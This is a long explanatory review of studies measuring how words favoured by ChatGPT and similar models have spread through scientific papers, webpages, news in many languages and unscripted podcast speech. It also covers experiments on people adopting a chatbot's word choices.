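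The 89% is the share of papers with signs of model use anywhere in their main sections, not the share of text that models wrote. For random 255-word passages, the December estimate was 68% in Discussion sections and 32% in Methods. Across 2025, the estimate for full papers was 85% for South Korea and 28% for the United Kingdom. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing.

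In a simulation with known shares, the method's estimates were within two percentage points of the correct values. But the human word frequencies were also known in the simulation. For the real data, the researchers had to project them from 2018–2022, and by the end of 2025 that projection extended three years past the last reliable observation.

### How much of the scientific vocabulary has changed

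Many papers can count as affected even if the language has changed little, since one marker word is enough to count a paper. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 2.5 million full papers published between 2015 and 2025. They grouped the inflected forms of the 20,000 most common English words, which left 14,484 words, and tested each for a change of trend after 2022. They found a change in slightly over a thousand words, of which 796 had surged, 199 had declined, and 71 had risen and then dropped.

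Words such as "underscore" and "establish" surged, while words such as "good" and "happen" declined. "Delve", "realm" and "intricate" rose and then dropped. "Delve" was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Bekkerman and colleagues think both newer models and public awareness of AI vocabulary could explain the fall. The changes in word use were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics.

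Most earlier research used abstracts, which authors might be especially likely to polish with a model. The new study suggests that abstracts give a fair picture of the growth. Among preprints, the frequency of 20 surging words rose by 128% in abstracts between 2015 and 2025, and by 131% in body text. The words were about twice as frequent in abstracts throughout, including before ChatGPT's release.

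Bekkerman and colleagues found changes in about 7% of the common words they tested. They call the affected vocabulary negligible beside the tens of millions of distinct words in their data, but this comparison makes the change look smaller than it is. English has far fewer words in ordinary use, so most of those items must be names, codes, rare technical terms and errors in the extracted text.

Their measurements of lexical diversity are better evidence that the vocabulary as a whole has changed little. For each paper, they calculated the proportion of distinct words in each stretch of 50 words and averaged the results. The trend did not change significantly after 2022 in any of the five disciplines. But each test used only eleven yearly values, and the results for physics and mathematics narrowly missed the threshold for significance, both in the direction of more variety. The tests could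 therefore have missed a modest change. The measure also covers only variety within a paper, so it can't show whether different writers are becoming more alike.

Miletić and Falk compared 37,760 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release and found that 13% of the shared vocabulary had become significantly more or less common. Their test didn't account for earlier trends, so it also picked up ordinary changes in research topics, such as the decline of "embedding" and the rise of "prompt". But the changes in style match those that Bekkerman and colleagues found. Plain words such as "use", "good" and "then" became less common, while "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" became more common. Of the significant changes, 55% were increases and 45% were decreases, which fits the idea that many of the words that became more common are replacing older ones.

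### Signs of AI on the web

Scientists write under unusual conditions, often in a second language and for reviewers who expect formal prose. The best recent evidence about other writing comes from the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed 490,000 English-language webpages, 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots that the nonprofit Common Crawl made between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran each page through Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and counted a page as showing signs of AI authorship or editing if it scored at least 0.2.

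In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages met that standard. Many pages on the web are older than ChatGPT, however, and among those with a publication date after its release, the share was 35%. The second figure is a better measure of what people now publish, but it is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of the pages carry a date in their code, and they aren't a random selection. Pew Research Center's methodology compares the result with that of Dolezal and colleagues, who used Internet Archive data and also found signs of AI in 35% of newly published websites.

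Commercial sites account for most of the growth. In the first half of 2021, the detector flagged about 1% of pages or fewer on every kind of domain. Five years later it flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but only 1.0% of .edu and 0.8% of .gov pages. The .gov figure is about five pages out of 669, so small changes from year to year mean little. The percentages also include pages of every age, so if universities and government agencies keep more old pages online than companies do, part of the difference reflects the age of the pages rather than how their current authors write.

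Bestvater and colleagues also counted four features directly, using only pages dated after ChatGPT's release. One was a vocabulary index of 27 words and phrases, including "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal". Another was negative parallelism, the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction.

| Half-year beginning | Em dashes per 10,000 words | Oxford commas | AI vocabulary | Negative parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
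| January 2023 | 5.79 | 34.04 | 11.94 | 0.87 |
| July 2023 | 4.20 | 42.57 | 21.42 | 1.88 |
| January 2024 | 5.32 | 46.25 | 25.66 | 1.90 |
| July 2024 | 4.58 | 44.06 | 23.56 | 2.08 |
| January 2025 | 6.30 | 48.35 | 24.79 | 2.52 |
| July 2025 | 8.58 | 51.08 | 28.15 | 2.72 |
| January 2026 | 11.19 | 55.51 | 26.02 | 2.36 |

The features spread at different times. AI vocabulary more than doubled within a year and then grew slowly, reaching 28.15 in the second half of 2025 before slipping to 26.02. Em dash use hardly changed until the second half of 2024 and then more than doubled, from 4.58 to 11.19. One lower value isn't enough to show that AI vocabulary has peaked, but its growth has at least levelled off, while em dash use is still rising.

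A likely reason is that the word list stays the same while the models change. It contains several words that early ChatGPT used often, such as "delve" and "intricate", which have since declined in scientific papers. If newer models use other words instead, the index can stay flat while the amount of model-written text grows. The index also includes "key", "significant" and "essential", which are so common in human writing that they can obscure changes in the rarer words.

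### Detector errors and the changing mix of pages

Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages in the years before ChatGPT, and most of these were probably false alarms. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches every AI page, a measured share of 10% means a true share of about 9%. If it has the same false-alarm rate but misses a fifth of AI pages, the true share is about 11%. Errors of this size don't change the main result, but they matter a great deal for the .edu and .gov figures, which are barely above the false-alarm rate.

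As a check, the Pew team ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. High agreement is expected even by chance, because both detectors classify most pages as human-written. The reported kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.61, which implies that two detectors flagging pages at random at the same rates would agree on about 90% of them. The same company made both detectors, so they may make the same mistakes. The overall trend was similar with either detector, but the classification of a single page is much less reliable.

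Changes in the mix of pages are harder to correct for. A dated page in the early 2023 sample was at most a few months old, whereas one in the 2026 sample could be more than three years old. The kinds of sites that supply dates may also have changed. These changes matter because the features vary so much between genres. The latest em dash figure is 1.1 per 1,000 words, well below the average of 3.2 that Freeburg found in eight published human essays. A sample with more essays and fewer product pages would therefore contain more em dashes even if no one used AI. Common Crawl also misses pages behind paywalls and logins, so we can learn little from the study about private messages or much of the paid press.

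### Other languages

If models have general habits of style, the words they overuse in English should have overused equivalents in other languages. Juzek (2026) tested this on news text in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*. For each language, he had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini complete up to 100,000 half-sentences from 2020 and 2021, then compared its endings with the originals. In English, "emphasize" appeared 5,180 times in the opening words of the model's endings and 16 times in those of the human endings. Verbs with a similar meaning ranked among the model's 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

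Juzek then took the 20 words the model overused most in each language and compared their frequency in real news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. The words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages and less common in the other eight. The average change across all 34 was a 15.1% increase, with the largest increases in Romanian (88.9%) and German (70.8%). The frequency of a comparison set of words, which the model used about as often as people do, fell by 4.5%. The average increase is small compared with the changes in scientific English.

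Korean was one of those eight, and *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) may help to explain why. Lee applied the excess-vocabulary method to 398,296 abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. Korean attaches many endings to its verbs, so Lee counted all forms of a verb together. The abstracts showed no excess vocabulary in 2023. It began only in late 2024, when Juzek's news data ended. By 2026, the verb *sisahada* ("suggest" or "imply") appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, against an expected 5.3%, and the plain verb *araboda* ("look into") had fallen to a quarter of its expected level.

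Most of the articles also have an English abstract, where the excess appeared about a year earlier. But the Korean text is not simply a translation of model-written English. Typical traces of translation became rarer as the new words spread, and the Korean shift also occurred in articles whose English abstracts showed no sign of it. Lee also had five models write Korean abstracts, and these contained most of the rising words. The favoured words changed between 2025 and 2026 as new generations of models appeared, as they have in English. In a smaller comparison, related words also rose in Vietnamese, including the verb for "emphasize".

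Estimates from Lee's data depend heavily on the method. The set-based minimum from Kobak and colleagues gives 33.0% for 2026, and the newer estimator from Holzwarth and colleagues gives 72.1%. When Lee kept only the words that three language models all classified as style, the 33.0% fell to 14.7%. So more than half of that minimum depends on words that at least one model did not classify as purely stylistic, and changes in research topics could explain some of their growth. Even 14.7% is far above the false excess the method produced when Lee tested it on years before ChatGPT, which was at most 2.9 points.

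### Why these counts do not show uptake

All of the estimates depend on an assumption about how people write without a model. If people pick up the models' words, that baseline rises, and the methods count the new human habit as model text. The effect could be large in the data from Holzwarth and colleagues, who compared countries using one fixed set of marker words. The share of all papers containing at least one of these words rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025. If authors working without a model had stayed at 83%, the estimated share of papers edited by models would be (95 - 83)/(100 - 83), or about 71%, close to the 68% obtained with the projected trend. If these authors had instead adopted enough of the words to reach 90%, the estimate would be only 50%.

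Avoidance has the opposite effect. An author who deletes "delve" from a model's draft makes the model's use harder to detect, and one who stops using the word altogether lowers the human baseline. Both biomedical papers acknowledge that their methods cannot separate uptake from direct use of an LLM, and both predict that uptake will be smaller and slower. That is plausible, because a model can change a whole document in seconds, but the word counts can't test it.

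Detectors don't solve the problem either, because they look for statistical patterns typical of model prose, and a person who has absorbed those patterns could trigger a detector without using a model. The em dash and vocabulary figures in Pew's table cover all pages dated after ChatGPT's release, whether people or models wrote them.

Lee found that in 2026, only 7.3% of the Korean abstracts with a rising word also contained *salpyeoboda*, a traditional verb for "examine", compared with 12.7% of the other abstracts. If people were picking up the new words one at a time, those words should often appear beside older, plainer ones. Instead, whole abstracts seem to have switched from one style to the other, as they would if a model had drafted or rewritten them. Lee notes that an author who had adopted the entire style would leave the same pattern.

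## Whether people now use these words when they speak

Unscripted speech is better evidence than papers or webpages of whether people have adopted these words, because speakers can't paste in a model's text. But much public speech is read from a script. A Labour MP told PoliticsHome that many colleagues use tools such as ChatGPT to draft speeches, and that his team plays "ChatGPT Bingo" with openings such as "I rise to speak in support of". According to Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches*, "I rise to speak" has become much more common in the House of Commons, although MPs have used it for almost 200 years.

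Official transcripts rarely show whether a politician was improvising. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, point out that speakers may recite an LLM's draft, and that transcribers usually remove filler words and correct the grammar. They studied written texts instead, and found AI-assisted content in 243 of about 4,200 texts from Westminster, according to Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency*. TecScience reports that a Mexican team searched legislators' speeches for traces of LLMs, such as mechanical lists of points. But the team was trying to detect speeches drafted with ChatGPT, not to find out whether legislators had started using its words themselves.

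Evidence from lectures has a similar weakness. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks from three machine learning conferences. They tracked eight words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "significant", "crucial" and "comprehensive". At the one conference where they compared abstracts and talks for the same papers, the words became more common in both after 2022, but the increase was smaller in the talks. We would expect this if LLMs put many of the words into the abstracts and only some entered the researchers' own vocabulary, but also if some researchers wrote their talks with an LLM, which Geng and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

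Yakura and colleagues found that "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" became more common in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Most of those talks were prepared too, so the researchers used podcasts for their main test, because people often talk without a script there.

### Finding unscripted conversation

Yakura and colleagues revised the podcast study in July 2026, with more episodes and a stricter filter. The earlier filter only checked that an episode was a dialogue, so scripted dialogue could pass. Press accounts still quote earlier figures. Worldcrunch, for example, published an interview that puts the study's size at 771,000 podcast episodes and the growth in the use of "delve" at 50% a year.

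For the new version, the researchers sampled 1,407,131 English-language podcast episodes from January 2017 to April 2026, covering science and technology, education, business, sport and a broad sample of other categories. They left out religious podcasts because only 16% of their episodes in an earlier sample contained real conversation.

The first filter removed monologues. Software separated the voices in a ten-minute excerpt from the middle of each episode, and the researchers kept only episodes with at least two speakers and four exchanges. The second filter removed conversations that sounded scripted. Three research assistants, who didn't know the purpose of the study, listened to 399 episodes and rated them from 1 (clearly scripted) to 4 (clearly spontaneous). They judged only by hesitations, filler words, repetitions and slips, and treated about five of these in 30 seconds as the dividing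 line. The researchers trained a classifier on these ratings and kept episodes that it scored above 3. At that threshold it was right about 90% of the time. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of conversation.

The researchers transcribed everything with one program. In YouTube's own transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software. A program that stays the same makes similar errors every year, so its errors shouldn't produce a jump at the end of 2022.

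The researchers measured a word's use as the share of each month's episodes that contained it at least once, so an episode in which the host said "delve" twenty times counted once. They also had a language model check the meaning of the words that ChatGPT favours, so that mentions of Taylor Swift, for example, would not count as uses of "swift".

### Scoring the words and building a control

Yakura and colleagues identified ChatGPT's favourite words by having three early GPT models revise scientific abstracts. They then compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after:

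GPT score = ln(odds after revision / odds before revision)

The odds are the share of abstracts with the word divided by the share without it. If 1% of the originals and 10% of the revisions contain a word, its odds rise 11-fold, from 1/99 to 10/90, which gives a score of 2.4. The published scores combine results from several models, instructions and sources of abstracts. "Delve" had the highest score, at over 4, which means that revision raised its odds more than 50-fold.

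The harder problem is to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. The podcast study uses a synthetic control for this. Economists have used the same method to study California's tobacco control programme, by comparing California with a weighted mix of other states. The podcast study compares "delve" with a weighted mix of other words.

The researchers first removed the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since people who take up a word may use its synonyms less. They also removed words that the GPT models clearly overused or underused. From the remaining words, they chose the 100 whose use had changed most like that of "delve" during the six years before ChatGPT's release. They then looked for the weighted average of these "donor" words that best matched "delve" over those years, using non-negative weights that added up to 1.

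Most of the 100 donors received no weight. Five words made up 82% of the control for "delve": "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). The method needs words with a similar history, whatever their meaning. The weights stay fixed after the release, and the weighted average estimates how often "delve" would have been used if the earlier relationship had continued. If the control predicts that 100 in 10,000 episodes will contain the word and 144 do, the gap is 44%.

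Any word will drift from its control to some extent. To find out how much drift is normal, Yakura and colleagues ran a placebo test, repeating the procedure for each of the 100 donor words as though ChatGPT had favoured it. For every word, they divided the prediction error after ChatGPT's release by the error before it. "Delve" had a higher ratio than any of the donor words, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 placebo words.

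### The rise and fall of "delve"

The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its control in months 13 to 18 after ChatGPT's release and in the last six months of data. The 95% intervals come from the placebo words.

| Podcasts | Dec 2023 to May 2024 | 95% interval | Nov 2025 to Apr 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | +22% to +63% | -15% | -35% to +8% |
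| Education | +32% | -5% to +75% | -11% | -40% to +31% |
| Business | +31% | 0% to +67% | -30% | -50% to +3% |
| Broad sample | +9% | -15% to +32% | -35% | -57% to -7% |
| Sport | -7% | -40% to +41% | -38% | -68% to +13% |

The rise is clear only in science and technology. The interval for business starts at zero, the one for education includes a small fall, and neither sport nor the broad sample shows a clear rise. The estimates are highest where speakers probably had the most contact with ChatGPT, as we would expect if it caused the change. But the intervals overlap so much that the order of the categories could be partly chance. Yakura and colleagues describe people as taking up ChatGPT's words "at a population scale". The broad sample doesn't support this, at least for "delve", although it doesn't rule out an increase of 20% or 30%.

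The gap peaked around mid-2024 and then shrank quickly. The turn came at about the time OpenAI gave free users a newer model and more people were learning to associate "delve" with AI. By the last six months, "delve" was below its control in all five groups. The shortfall is clearly larger than normal drift only in the broad sample, where the word had never clearly risen. People who had never picked up "delve" may therefore have begun to avoid it. The control is also less reliable in those months, because it projects a relationship from before December 2022 more than three years ahead.

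### Other words ChatGPT favoured

One word could rise for reasons of its own, so Yakura and colleagues applied the same method to 3,535 word stems in the science and technology podcasts. For each word, they fitted a line to the gap between its actual use and its control, and allowed the slope to change when ChatGPT came out:

gap(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t - T)

t is time in years, T is the release date, and the gap is on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The key number is c, the change in slope over the 18 months after release. A value of 0.030 means a word's use began to grow about 7% a year faster than before, relative to its control.

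Of the 36 words in the top 1% of GPT scores, 28 sped up after the release. For 13 of these the change was credible, meaning the 95% interval for c excluded zero. The other eight slowed down, two of them credibly. One of those two was "underscore", among the best-known AI words in scientific writing. Across all 36 words, c averaged 0.030, which adds up to about 11% by the end of the 18 months. The typical change was therefore much smaller than the one for "delve". The median word peaked about 50% above its control, according to the paper, but a word's peak will always look more dramatic than its average growth.

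The effect weakens as the GPT score falls. The average change was 0.030 for the top 1% of words, 0.025 for the top 2%, 0.013 for the top 10% and 0.004 for the whole vocabulary. Leaving out "delve" only lowered the top 1% average to 0.027. To test for chance, the researchers shuffled the scores among the words 1,000 times, and the top 1% average seldom exceeded 0.013. The gradient is better evidence than the increases alone, because many words change for unrelated reasons. "Python" and "gpu" also rose after 2022, as interest in machine learning grew, but their GPT scores are near the middle of the range.

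Some of the words have lasted longer than "delve". "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" were still above their controls in the most recent data.

Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech, although plain words such as "good" became rarer in scientific papers. If podcast hosts had simply been reading out scripts written by a model, the avoided words should have become rarer in podcasts too. The result fits better with speakers adding a few words to their vocabulary and keeping the rest.

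### A smaller study with the same shows before and after

Anderson and colleagues took a simpler approach. They chose 17 popular science and technology podcasts, including *Radiolab* and Lex Fridman's interviews, after listening to an episode of each candidate to confirm that people were talking freely. They took as many episodes of each show from before 2022 (mostly 2019 to 2021) as from after it (2023 to 2025). The 1,326 episodes contain 22.1 million words.

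The researchers searched for 34 words that earlier research had linked to LLMs and found 20. Fourteen of the 20 became more common and six became rarer. The average increase, weighted towards the words with more data, was about 23%, which is very unlikely to be chance. As a baseline, they used 87 synonyms of the AI-associated words, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve". These rose by about 3%, which could easily be chance.

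Five of the increases were statistically significant individually: "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant". The rise of "align" may have little to do with model style, because people on technology podcasts now talk more about aligning AI with human values. "Delve" rose from 2.93 to 4.30 uses per million words, but this 47% increase was not statistically significant.

The two studies' estimates are almost the same, at 47% and 44%, even though their results appear to conflict. Anderson and colleagues had less data. The frequencies they report correspond to about 32 uses of "delve" before 2022 and 50 after it. With counts this low, the data are compatible with anything from a small fall to more than a doubling. Their later period also runs into 2025, by which time "delve" was already declining in the larger study, and including those months would tend to lower the average.

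The studies disagree about "crucial". It is one of the 13 words with a credible rise in the larger study, but in the 17 podcasts it fell from about 208 uses to 167. The small number of shows may explain the difference. Anderson and colleagues matched the number of episodes from each podcast but could not match their length, and Lex Fridman's episodes became much longer. His show's share of all the words rose from about 21% in the earlier period to 31% in the later one, so the vocabulary of one host and his guests could have shifted the totals.

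### Could these words have risen without ChatGPT?

Many of the words ChatGPT uses unusually often were already becoming more common before its release, so Anderson and colleagues leave open whether ChatGPT caused the recent changes. They compare these changes to the spread of "dude" and "awesome" in the mid-2000s. Their before-and-after comparison can't distinguish a word whose trend changed in 2022 from one that kept growing at its old rate, but a synthetic control can, because it is built to match the word's earlier growth.

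Some of these words might have been about to spread faster anyway, which is harder to rule out. New words often spread slowly at first and then quickly, and ChatGPT could have learned to favour words that people were just beginning to adopt. To test this, Yakura and colleagues recalculated the average change in slope for the 36 words as if ChatGPT had been released in other months. For 28 earlier dates, the average was close to zero (0.0004). It was 0.033 at the real release date and peaked at 0.042 in September 2023. This delay makes sense if people need time to pick up a word.

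This test makes it unlikely that the use of these words speeds up at random. It is weaker than 28 separate checks because the dates are a month apart and neighbouring ones share most of their data. Each check also needed 18 months of data between its date and ChatGPT's release, so the latest date was in the first half of 2021. If use of the words had begun to speed up for some other reason in early 2022, this would be hard to distinguish from an effect of the release. Even so, such a coincidence would have to affect many words with little in common except that early GPT models overused them.

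ChatGPT could also have changed how often speakers used the donor words, which would make those words a poor guide to what would have happened without it. The estimated effect on "delve" would be too small if ChatGPT made speakers use the donors more, and too large if it made speakers use them less. Yakura and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but argue that the gap would still show that words ChatGPT favours became more common relative to words it treats neutrally.

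Other events can also affect the control. "Dose" makes up a fifth of the control for "delve", and podcasters presumably talked about vaccine doses less once the pandemic had eased. But even a 30% fall in the use of "dose" would have lowered the control by only about 7%, far too little to explain a gap of 44%. The researchers also found the effect with other sets of donors, though the evidence was weaker. The p-value rose from 0.01 to 0.04 when they spread the weight across all 100 words according to how similar their histories were, and to 0.05 when they chose donors without regard to meaning or GPT score.

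### Who is speaking, and where they got the words

Podcast hosts and guests choose to talk in public, and those on science and technology shows probably use chatbots more than most people do. Anderson and colleagues picked such shows because language change often begins in a particular group. They would expect no noticeable change in rural sermons.

The mix of speakers can also change over time. If podcasts that started after 2022 had more academics as guests, "delve" could become more common without anyone changing how they talk. The larger study is more exposed to this problem because it draws new episodes from tens of thousands of shows each quarter. When the researchers removed the ten science and technology shows that used "delve" most, the rise stayed the same, so those few shows don't explain it. That check doesn't rule out a broader change in who makes podcasts. The other study reduces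 the problem by using the same 17 shows in both periods, although their guests still change. The two studies compensate for some of each other's weaknesses, and both find a moderate rise in these words as a group.

Neither study followed individual speakers or identified who had used ChatGPT. Anderson and colleagues say that a strong causal claim would need a long-term study that tracks both people's exposure to LLM language and their word choices. The closest substitute so far is a 496-person experiment that Yakura and colleagues added to their paper. It shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot.

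Many speakers may have learned the words from other people. In the Worldcrunch interview, the researchers suggest that people who rarely use ChatGPT pick up its vocabulary from friends and colleagues who use it a lot. Their paper illustrates this with a simulation of 2,000 speakers who copy word choices from their neighbours in a network. Adding one source that always uses the favoured word, in contact with 0.5% to 10% of the speakers, also raised the word's use among speakers who had no direct contact with the source. The simulation shows how indirect spread could work but doesn't measure how much of it happened. It also assumes that the source never changes its vocabulary, whereas OpenAI's models stopped favouring "delve".

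Indirect spread makes ChatGPT's effect harder to measure, because people who don't use it are no longer an unaffected comparison group. It also means the podcast figures combine uptake from several sources, including talking to a chatbot, reading model-written text and listening to other people.

Both podcast studies cover only English. Juzek covered 34 languages but studied news articles, and a model may have written some of those words. The podcast studies also count single words, so they can't show whether speakers have adopted longer phrases or patterns such as "it's not X, it's Y". Professionals in Tech Times UK's *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (2026) describe hearing chatbot-style phrases and compliments in their own conversations. These are anecdotes, and people who expect to sound like a chatbot may start noticing phrases they have always used.

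A similar study would be harder to do with the newest models. For about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, most users talked to a single model, GPT-3.5, which overused certain words unusually heavily. When it revised scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold. With GPT-5, the odds were 0.7 times the human level, and GPT-5 no longer overused most of the other signature words. People also now use models from several companies, so a new word would be harder to trace to any one of them.

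## How talking with a chatbot changes a person's word choice

The podcast studies couldn't show how any one speaker had picked up ChatGPT's words. Conversation is a likely route, because people tend to reuse the words of whoever they are talking to, which psychologists call lexical alignment. If a friend calls your sofa a "couch", you will probably call it a couch too, at least for the rest of the conversation.

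Researchers often use a picture game to study whether people adopt a partner's words. On one turn, a player reads a name that the partner has apparently typed and picks the matching picture. On the next, the player names a picture for the partner. Some pictures have a common name and a less common one, such as "basket" and "hamper". The partner's answers actually come from a script, so the researchers control which name the player sees and can count how often the player repeats it.

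*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments with games of this kind. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was a computer. Participants repeated their partner's words in both cases, but more often when they believed the partner was a computer. They also repeated a computer's words more often when they believed it was basic than when they believed it was advanced.

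Beliefs about the partner therefore affect word choice, but they may not be the only cause. *Linguistic alignment between humans and computers* distinguishes two kinds of mechanism. One works inside the language system regardless of what the speaker believes. For example, a word is easier to retrieve just after someone has used it. The other depends on the speaker's wish to be understood or liked. If people choose a word to help a clumsy computer, they should stop using it when they turn to someone else, and a fluent chatbot needs less of this help. But a word that has become easier to retrieve could turn up in any later conversation.

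In a spot-the-difference game described in *Alignment in Multimodal Interaction*, Oben and Brône found that players were more likely to adopt a word the more often their partner had used it.

### Alignment in real ChatGPT conversations

Picture games are artificial, so Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked for alignment in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that users had agreed to share. The study took up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and scored how strongly each side followed the other:

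score = P(reply has the word, given that the previous message has it) - P(reply has the word)

Suppose users write "method" in 5% of all their messages, but in 19% of those that come straight after a ChatGPT message containing it. The score is the difference, 0.14. Blevins calculated this score for 100 common nouns, most of which have synonyms, and for classes of function words such as articles and pronouns. The table shows the averages for English, with two collections of conversations between people for comparison.

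| Who is adapting | Nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| People in technical support chats | about 0.10 | about 0.02 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, and ChatGPT adapted to its users far more. ChatGPT also adapted more than its users did in the other seven languages, although Blevins had no conversations between people in those languages for comparison. Part of any noun score must come from the topic, since two parties discussing a recipe will both write "dish" even if neither is copying the other. The topic also affects the scores for conversations between people, so comparing those scores with ChatGPT's is more reliable than using the absolute numbers.

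Users did not steadily adapt more as a conversation went on. Ten of the 32 trends Blevins tested were statistically significant, some rising and others falling. Blevins points out that adapting to a partner at a steady rate can still make two people's language more alike over time. But the scores only compare each message with the one before it, so they can't show whether users kept any of the words after closing the chat.

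### How long a borrowed word lasts

Alignment can end with the conversation, while entrenchment is a change in memory. Repeated exposure to a word makes it come to mind more readily later, with other people and on other topics. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to test whether the person still uses the word after a delay and without the original conversation partner.

Few researchers have done this even for conversations between people. In *Lexical alignment persists across a 12 h interval*, Qiu, Ball and colleagues (2026) had 82 students play the picture game with a partner they believed was another student in the next cubicle. When the partner had used the less common name for a picture, the students also used it on 34% of trials a few turns later. Twelve hours later, they named the same pictures again with no reminder of the partner's choices and used the less common name on 20%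 of trials. When the partner had used the common name, the students used the less common one on only 1% or 2% of trials in either session. Half of the students slept between sessions and half stayed awake, but this made no difference.

About half of the effect remained after 12 hours. The students had also typed many of the names themselves in the first session, and the study can't separate the influence of their partner's words from that of their own. People who only read a chatbot's words may therefore retain less than people who also use them.

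### A picture game with a chatbot

Yakura and colleagues ran a similar test with a real chatbot in April 2026. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting data. They recruited 500 people online and excluded four who reported a colour vision deficiency, which left 496.

The researchers used 18 pairs of synonyms, including "cup" and "mug", "to fix" and "to repair", and "shiny" and "glossy". Each participant encountered nine of the pairs. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, had a hidden instruction to use only one word from each pair. The researchers randomly chose which participants would get "cup" and which would get "mug", so a general preference for "cup" could not produce the result.

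The game had 12 rounds. In each, the participant saw six pictures and chatted with the chatbot to work out which one it had been given. The chatbot had an assigned word for each of the three details that identified the picture, and each assigned word came up in four rounds. After choosing a picture and learning whether the choice was right, the participant recorded a spoken description of the correct one. Participants said a word 61% of the time when the chatbot had used it, and 17% when the chatbot had used its synonym. The figures don't add up to 100% because a description could contain both words or neither.

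Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. Afterwards, without the chatbot, they described three pictures they had never seen so that a future player could identify them. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. The gap had narrowed from 44 percentage points to 36.

The researchers next asked participants whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language, and only 15 people, or 3%, had spotted the pattern. In the last phase, participants saw a picture for each pair of words and chose the word they would rather use. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

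The effect seems weaker in the forced choice than in the spoken descriptions. About 72% of the descriptions with either word used the chatbot's word, assuming few contained both. The difference may arise because exposure mainly affects which word comes to mind first, and people who see both words, as raters comparing two answers often do, don't have to recall either. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation.

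### What three minutes can show

Yakura and colleagues interpret the result as entrenchment, and parts of the design support this interpretation. The pictures were new, so participants weren't repeating a label they had learned for a particular image. The listener was also new, so participants had no reason to accommodate the chatbot. But the listener was a future player of the same game, and some participants may have treated the chatbot's words as the game's vocabulary. Participants had also said many of these words aloud themselves during the game.

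The bigger weakness is that Yakura and colleagues had no later session, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone still preferred "mug" after a week. They describe their result as an early signal. If the effect faded as quickly as it did among the students in the 12-hour study, the 36-point gap would be about 19 points by the next morning, but that is a guess from a different task.

The experiment also differed from ordinary chatbot use in a way that probably enlarged the effect. The chatbot had a hidden instruction never to repeat a participant's synonym, so a participant who typed "cup" would get an answer about a "mug", round after round. Blevins found that ChatGPT readily adopts its users' nouns when not instructed otherwise. In an everyday chat, the model might well have switched to "cup" and given the user no alternative to copy. On the other hand, the game lasted only 12 rounds,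 while regular users see, for months, some of the words a model uses unusually often.

The choice of words also limits the result. Yakura and colleagues deliberately picked pairs in which both words are familiar and neither is more formal. Almost everyone already says both "cup" and "mug", and switching between them carries no social risk. "Delve" is rarer and more bookish than "explore", and a speaker might understand it but feel silly saying it. The 12-hour study offers some evidence that people will also adopt a less common word, since the students took up names that only 3% of people produced unprompted. But "hamper" is still an everyday word for a visible object. None of these experiments tested whether people adopt a word that would make them sound more formal.

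The experiment also didn't include a human partner, so it can't show whether a chatbot has more or less influence than a person would in the same game. Yakura and colleagues say the 36-point effect is comparable to those in studies of conversation between people, which fits what Blevins found in real chats. The experiment does show that a short typed exchange with a chatbot can change the words people say aloud minutes later, usually without their noticing. This makes the explanation of the podcast findings more plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in "delve" came from such conversations.

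### What remains after writing with an assistant

Many people also encounter a model's style by having it draft or correct their text. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested whether this leaves traces in what people later write without AI. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. They allowed some students, chosen at random, to use AI and forbade it to the others. About a week later, nearly all the students returned and wrote another essay on the same topic without AI or any other help.

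The researchers ran the essays through a detector from Pangram. In the first session, it flagged 6.6% of the text from students who weren't allowed to use AI. The share was 22.2 percentage points higher for students who were allowed to use it. A week later, when both groups wrote unaided, they differed by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. In both sessions, the AI group's essays were no more similar to one another than the other group's were.

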